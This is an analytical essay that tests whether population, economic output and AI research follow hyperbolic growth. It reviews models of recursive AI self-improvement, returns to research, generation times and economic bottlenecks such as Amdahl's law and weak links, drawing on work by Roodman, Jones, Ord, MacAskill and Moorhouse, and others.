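Even if we accept the numbers, they don't show steady acceleration. The next table uses the population estimates in DeLong (1998) and adds the current figure. The last column gives the year in which a hyperbola through the population at the start and end of each period would reach infinity. If population had followed one hyperbola throughout, every row would have the same date.

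| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 220 BCE |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 420 |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 2330 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 2110 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 2000 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 2000 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 2080 |
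| 1950–1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.8% | 2030 |
| 1998–2026 | 6,000 to 8,300 | 1.2% | 2100 |

Growth in the first millennium CE was only about a third as fast as in the millennium before it. A curve of this kind drawn through the figures for 1000 BCE and 1 CE would have reached infinity in the fifth century. A fit to many estimates is less erratic than one based on two points, but the singularity date it gives always depends heavily on the most recent data. If the 1950 population had been 2.6 billion instead of 2.5 billion, the date in that row would move from about 2080 to about 2060.

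Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, population would escape the main objection to the milestone lists, that their singularities tend to fall close to the date the list was made, because Charlemagne lived some 1,200 years before 2026. But the paper doesn't show the calculation, and the prediction in the table row that ends two centuries after Charlemagne is off by more than 700 years.

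In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The line was nearly straight from about 1700 to 2000 and would reach zero in 2030. The data before 1700 fit a much slower curve. It also accelerates, but its singularity is in the year 3130, and the world would have only about 0.8 billion people today if population had stayed on it. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. Naudé also places the start of rapid growth in about 1700, based on a statistical test on world output.

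So von Foerster was roughly right about only three of the twenty centuries he claimed to describe. The shape of the curve and the date it reaches infinity still depend on choices made by whoever fits it. Yakovenko mentions earlier work in which curves reaching infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 acceptably. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) uses another equation, in which growth switched from speeding up to slowing down in about 1970. If the earlier pattern had continued, population in that equation would have reached infinity as early as 2053.

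Yakovenko's own forecast is fragile in the same way. To keep the line from reaching zero, he replaced the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations already estimates the population at about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower, but his peak still looks too low and too early.

The safest conclusion is that growth sped up greatly between about 1500 and the 1960s. On DeLong's figures, annual population growth rose from 0.1% or less to almost 2%. The earlier data are too weak to show whether this was one long curve or a sudden change in the eighteenth century.

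### What has happened since

Population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s, and the economic record since then doesn't look hyperbolic either. Economists pay particular attention to "frontier" countries, which already use the best available technology and can't grow by copying others. The United States has been at or near the frontier for a long time. Roodman reports that its output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with remarkably little change in pace. Over the same period, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its long-run average throughout, growth in total output would have fallen from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

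The world as a whole has grown faster. Its output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of 3.7% a year, with much of the growth coming from poorer countries catching up. Even that is well below what a hyperbola would need. With Roodman's value for B, a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by nearly 9% now. His model can accommodate a slow period as a run of bad luck, but each further year of ordinary growth makes a date near 2047 less plausible.

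Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that productivity has not even been growing exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year. This is the part of output that the quantities of labour and equipment don't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% once it has reached 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared additive and exponential growth across countries and periods, using a statistical method that weighs models by how well they account for the data. The additive model did better even when they gave it a low starting probability. Professional forecasters' predictions also fitted the additive model better.

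Philippon finds that the yearly gain increased in about 1650, 1830 and 1930. These increases may be why US output per person can appear to grow at a steady percentage over two centuries, since they offset the slow fall in the growth rate between them. This pattern is closer to Hanson's picture than to Roodman's, because the acceleration comes in steps. It doesn't rule out another step, but there have been only three in almost four centuries, and none since 1930.

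### Could AI workers repair the loop?

The loop stopped accelerating population because people with more money did not have more children. Machines could avoid this problem, because a society can spend its extra income directly on more of them. Suppose AI systems could do the work of researchers, and a country spent a fixed share of its output on running them. Twice the output would pay for twice as many AI researchers. They would produce ideas faster, so output would grow faster and pay for still more of them. This version of Kremer's loop could also run much faster than the original, because copying a program takes far less time than raising and educating a person. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause if world output rises far above its present path.

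History gives this argument some support. Growth accelerated while the number of potential inventors was rising with output, and population growth slowed once births stopped responding to income, rather than because of a shortage of food or space. But this is a single case, and other causes were also at work. If Yakovenko is right that fossil fuels drove the acceleration after 1700, more researchers would not be enough to restart it.

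The record also can't show how productive an AI researcher would be, because every idea in it came from people. Roodman notes that the returns to research spending have been falling for a century. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a growing number of AI researchers might only maintain the constant yearly gains that Philippon describes. The argument also depends on AI replacing people at nearly every step. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but only a handful of human technicians, the researchers would still have to wait for the technicians.

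Past growth also doesn't establish how fast future growth would be. Hanson's ratio between past growth modes implies an economy that doubles in about 55 days. In another paper, quoted by a reader in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson used a model of machine intelligence to estimate that growth would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year. Output would then double every 18 months, which is about ten times as long as the ratio implies.

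## Why would AI that improves AI speed things up?

AI research could form a more direct loop than the one through economic output, because the systems it produces can do research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D) add to the workforce that does it, and how this larger workforce builds still better systems. In the loop Kurzweil described for computers, people still did most of the work, and better computers didn't increase the number of people.

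A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. Suppose a new AI system doubles the speed of research, but the next improvement of the same size needs three times as much research. That improvement will take one and a half times as long as the last one. So progress accelerates only if the speed of research grows faster than the amount of research each improvement needs.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he used the phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the extra thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He argued that human evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns, since natural selection kept favouring larger brains over millions of years. But those larger brains did not make natural selection any better at designing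 brains. The argument therefore supports the idea that more brain was worth having, but doesn't show how hard it is for a mind to design a better one.

### One equation, three outcomes

Most models of the loop reduce to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems at AI research, k sets the overall speed, and r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the amount of progress made each month, so the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles monthly progress, so the growth rate keeps rising and A grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity in a finite time. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last, although the amount added each month may still increase.

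The time needed to double A is proportional to A divided by A^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, this multiplier is about 0.87, and the doublings take 12 months, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite, at 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. With r = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.15, and the doublings take 12 months, 13.8, 15.8 and so on, with no limit to the total. The table gives the months needed to reach each level of A, starting from 1.

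| Level of A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 | 81 | 60 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| About 1 million | 1,211 | 240 | 87 |
| About 1 trillion | 20,578 | 480 | 92 |
| Infinity | never | never | 93 |

A millionfold improvement takes about seven years in one case and a century in another. But the two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 10.4 months in the faster case and 13.8 months in the slower one.

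Much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1, but values close to 1 on either side give similar results for a long time. A reaches 1,024 in 113 months with r = 1.02 and in 128 months with r = 0.98. With r = 1.02, A eventually goes to infinity, but only after 73 years, and something else would probably have changed by then.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the usual starting point in 1995. In Jones's equation, the progress made in a given period depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level that technology has already reached, A:

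dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, twice as many people working at once make less than twice as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. The power of A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls if L stays fixed. Steady exponential growth therefore requires ever more researchers.

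AI could supply them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, start from Jones's theory. Ord shows how the loop works in its simplest form, with A as the computational efficiency of AI systems that do research as well as people. If an AI system needs half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The number of AI researchers is therefore the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

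dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this is the equation from the worked example, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the gain from extra researchers then outweighs the growing difficulty. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research by 74%, but harder problems then slow it by 34%. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15%, and r is 1.2. If β is 1 instead, harder problems halve the speed, the growth rate falls by 13%, and r is 0.8.

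Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which the AI researchers get cheaper and more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But many cheap researchers might never solve a problem that none of them can understand.

### Have ideas become harder to find?

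The best-known evidence on β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results across many industries. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at its usual rate.

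Falling research productivity shows only that β is greater than zero, although people often cite these results against an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how β compares with λ. One way to compare them is to count how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. US income per person takes about 40 years to double, so the whole economy gained only about a third of a doubling for each doubling of effort. If AI systems had done all the research and their numbers had risen in step with the technology, the chip figures would imply acceleration, but the figures for the whole economy would not.

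In Jones's equation, this count equals λ/β. It is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is above 1, but the two numbers usually differ. For example, when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.33. Several papers also use the letter r for λ/β.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected estimates of this ratio for software and added a new one.

| Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
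|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI systems, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds | none given | 1–4 |

The chess figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and the language model figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but four of the six ranges extend well below 1.

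Researchers calculate such a ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and both are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5 times a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rates gives a ratio of about 0.5 at the low end and 2.7 at the high end. The result changes again if research effort includes the chips used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include them, and take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

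Past efficiency gains may also not continue if the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in AI algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useful only with more computing power, and capability stops rising soon after the number of chips does. But researchers may have found so many of these algorithms because they knew that bigger computers were coming. Without new chips, they would have had good reason to look for other kinds.

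### How quickly can one round go?

The curve for r = 1.2 goes to infinity because the equation treats improvement as continuous. But AI research proceeds in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains.

His first result concerns the equation itself. When progress is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Other formulas behave differently. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then

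dA/dt = kA log A

and growth is double-exponential, with no date of infinity. A is squared at regular intervals, so it might go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ord calls this a narrow zone, since a small amount of duplicated effort would be enough to leave it.

Rounds of finite length make the zone much wider. If every round takes at least a month, ability stays finite at every date, as the number of milestones did in the model with fixed steps of time. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that the gains from them add up to infinity. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies ability by an astronomical number. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, so that their total length is finite, even tiny, diminishing gains can produce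 a singularity as long as they add up to infinity.

A minimum generation time therefore changes the worked example. Suppose r is 1.2, each doubling of A takes one round, and no round can be shorter than three months. The first 11 doublings take 73 months, as before. The eleventh takes three months, and so does every one after it, so growth becomes exponential, though still very fast at 16-fold a year. By month 93, when the original curve reaches infinity, A has doubled 17 times, to about 131,000. It reaches a million in month 100 and a trillion in month 160.

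The gain per round might also keep growing. Suppose every round lasts three months from the start, and the gain in each follows the same equation, with the progress rate fixed at the start of the round. Ability rises by 16% in the first round and reaches about 9,000 times its starting level by month 93. By month 120 it is several hundred million times its starting level, and a single round multiplies it by more than six. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability remains finite at every date. Ord considers this kind of growth the default once a model includes the length of the rounds.

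Real generation times vary widely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones advance too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress when research capacity is high.

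More researchers can't shorten a round indefinitely, although they can in Jones's equation because λ is the same for any number of them. With λ at 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress 63,000 times faster. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating one another's work.

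Trammell proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of a factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, the explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly than AI, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Almost nobody has measured which case is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

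The loop could still be fast even if r is 1 or less. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, the world would get a decade's worth of AI progress every year, though the curve would keep its old shape.

### When only part of the research speeds up

A constant r also assumes that the strength of the feedback never changes. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. With the amount of computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, progress accelerates if

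a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones
- b is the effect of efficiency on capability
- c is the effect of capability on discovery

The left-hand side plays the same role as r. If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the AI researchers have plenty of ideas but have to queue for chips to test them, more capability helps less, and c might fall to 0.5. The total is then 0.8 and progress slows in proportional terms, even though the AI systems are no worse than before. A shortage of data or human judgement could have the same effect. So even complete automation of AI research would not cause Good's intelligence explosion if the total stayed below 1.

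The total can also be above 1 for a while and then fall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

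Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve rapidly at speeding up code and at other work that computers can check quickly, but much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might spread if the narrow systems discovered, for example, how to learn new tasks from far fewer examples. They roughly estimate that the feedback is still below the threshold, because each point of capability raises research productivity by 9% and 15% would be needed.

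This approach avoids having to know exactly how human and AI researchers combine, but it requires measuring the elasticities, which is difficult. Almost no data exist on c in particular. The condition also describes only whether the growth rate is rising or falling at one moment, so it can't provide a date.

Tadepalli derives the elasticities from the tasks that make up AI research. In Jones's equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this absurd, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

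If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks instantly and nothing can substitute for the rest. The human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10%, so research goes at most ten times as fast. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, to the degree that Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 370 times.

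If capability is the only thing that improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to run all of it. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and the problems keep getting harder.

To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses "time horizons" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli combines the growth in time horizons with the lengths of 96 test tasks and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. The returns to capability and efficiency both need to be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability, well above that threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, only just above it.

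Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, and the 96 tasks may be a poor guide to AI research. Long projects with no clear measure of success are hard to turn into tests, and they may be the last that AI learns to do.

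### Loops beyond one company's software

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed and that each company improves its AI in isolation. In practice, companies learn from one another and spend their revenue on more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that shared improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. Suppose a 1% improvement at one company leads to a further 0.7% improvement in its own next system and 0.4% in a rival's. The company's gains would shrink each round if it worked alone, but the two improvements total 1.1%, which is more than the original 1%.

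Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors that help one another, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automate software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. The result shows how much weak loops can add to a strong one, but the singularity is the point where a curve goes to infinity, and Trammell's limit on parallel work would delay or prevent it.

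The research organisation Forethought, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and about 80% for one through producing more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but the order makes sense. Chip technology has improved a great deal for each doubling of research effort, and making more chips doesn't require new ideas, because a second factory can copy the first. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, since software can change in months while new chip factories take years to build.

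## Would faster AI research make everything else faster?

AI that improves AI produces only better AI. For medicine, energy or transport to change faster too, AI systems would have to do research in those fields, and people or robots would have to build and use the results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this would happen quickly, and that a century of technological progress would probably fit into a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as people do. They imagine the past century running ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929. The atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began.

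### A century in a decade

The argument starts from the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such systems was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year.

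They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because an increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase of 4%. Measured by doublings, the ratio is about 80, because AI research effort would double every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years. Either way, AI's contribution could go from negligible to dominant very quickly. If AI did 1% as much research as people in one year, it would do 25% as much the next year and more than six times as much the year after.

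MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research. In the conservative one, developers can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage puts the conservative figure at ten billion, which doesn't match fivefold growth.) In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

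They then allow for diminishing returns, using Jones's equation with λ at 0.75 for duplicated effort and β at 2.4 for ideas becoming harder to find. They define a century of progress as a hundred years of productivity growth at 1.25% a year, which multiplies productivity by about 3.5. Making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find takes 40% more effort each year, which multiplies effort by a further 29 after ten years. Together, these require research effort to rise about 600-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is thousands of times larger, and by their calculation it would bring more than 300 years of progress.

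With these values, the returns parameter for technology as a whole is far below 1, so the argument works only if AI research effort keeps growing for other reasons, such as more chips and better algorithms. The argument also extrapolates a long way, because the estimate of β comes from a period in which the number of researchers rose about 20-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to a ten-million-fold rise.

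Research needs equipment and physical work as well as thought. Wages make up about 70% of US research spending, so they give thinking a weight of 70% and everything physical a weight of 30%. With those weights, the required increase in thinking rises to roughly 10,000-fold if laboratories don't grow, still far less than the increase in their conservative scenario. They are less confident about steps that must happen one after another. In a footnote, they try a formula in which extra researchers help less and less because many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they accept that the case "no longer seems clear".

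### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to faster production. Until now, machines have needed workers, so a country that doubled its machines without adding people got much less than twice the output. If robots and AI could do nearly all the work, they could mine metal, make parts, assemble more robots and build new factories. Each new factory would add capacity to build others.

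They offer two rough calculations of the speed. For the first, suppose automated factories could double their number in two years if they did nothing else, but use only three-quarters of their capacity to build new factories. Their number then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. For the second, suppose a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year. Its work is worth $250,000 a year, so after running costs of $25,000 a year, it pays for itself in less than six months.

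The two-year figure is consistent with current construction times. Power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. But Tesla could buy machine tools, chips and steel from the rest of the world economy. An industry that reproduced itself would also have to expand production of all of these, and whichever grew slowest would set the doubling time. The robot calculation measures financial return rather than production. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall, so each new robot would take longer to pay for itself.

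MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that much faster growth is physically possible. They don't predict that industry would grow that fast, and they expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first robots. They also see plenty of room for growth. People use energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times what people use now. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, it would reach that level in about 17 years.

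### When one step stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks: 90 for design and analysis and ten for a physical test. AI makes the design and analysis 1,000 times faster, so they take about 15 hours. The test still takes ten weeks, so the whole project takes 10.09 weeks, which is just under ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table shows the speedup with the ten-week test and with a test shortened to one week.

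| Speed-up of design and analysis | Whole project, ten-week test | Whole project, one-week test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 53 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 92 times |
| Infinite | 10 times | 100 times |

A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. If a tenth of the work in every field could not be sped up, tenfold would be the most AI could achieve. If a fifth could not, the limit would be fivefold, and a decade would bring at most 50 years of progress.

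The main reply to this argument, shown in the last column, is that a bottleneck limits the speed-up only while it remains. Once the test takes up 99% of the project, any further effort will go into shortening it. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect growing pressure to automate the tasks that still need people. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. In some fields, they could replace experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already done this on a large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what it produced in one. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and drug designers need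 to know more than a protein's shape.

Laboratories could also run more experiments in parallel, but some experiments have to wait for earlier ones, as Trammell argues about AI research. If each four-year drug trial builds on the one before, five trials take 20 years, however many researchers there are.

### Weak links in the economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, starting from Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in a sector such as farming, its products get cheaper and it often shrinks as a share of the economy. Sectors that improve slowly, such as many services, take up a larger share. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow sectors, or on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

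The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's explanation, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that a computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. This is good evidence that a vast improvement in one input can leave growth unchanged, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could also decide which calculations to do.

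Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. At 1 or above, infinite productivity in a single task would be enough to make total output infinite. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

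(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The next table applies this formula to three cases.

| What AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All work done by thinking (a third) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. On that assumption, even infinitely productive thinking would raise output by less than 20%.

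Much of the gap between this and a century in a decade comes from the value of σ. The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to combine thought with laboratory work sets this elasticity to exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In their formula, a million times as much thinking in the same laboratories counts as about 16,000 times as much research. If σ were 0.3 and thinking still had a weight of 70%, even infinite thinking would count as only 1.7 times as much research. But 0.3 is a value for the whole economy, and research may be more flexible. It may also become more so as scientists redesign their methods around abundant thinking.

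Those figures describe a single jump in productivity. Jones and Tonetti study growth over time by simulating an economy in which new ideas help automate more tasks, and automation helps produce more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

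Long-run growth therefore depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes in both versions. If a few per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower version, the two outcomes look almost the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth figures would not show which one was coming.

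The simulations depend on how much work machines had taken over in each period. To measure this, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when they were automated. They call this measurement "heroic". They calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

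*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post, argues that automation will come sooner than Jones's model allows, and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2025) also objects to the model, but on the grounds that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if total growth is slow. Cheap, abundant products can change people's lives while their share of the economy shrinks, so weak links limit total output more than they limit technological change.

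### Harder problems and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises a more extreme claim than a century of progress in a decade. He disputes that a sustained explosion will leave AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but many of his reasons apply to technology in general. One is that ideas get harder to find, which he illustrates with examples from medicine and farming. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

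He is probably right about that, but MacAskill and Moorhouse already assume that ideas get steeply harder to find. They still arrive at a century of progress in a decade because they expect research effort to grow much faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples would defeat their argument only if AI research effort grew far more slowly than they expect, or if problems became harder much more steeply than they have so far.

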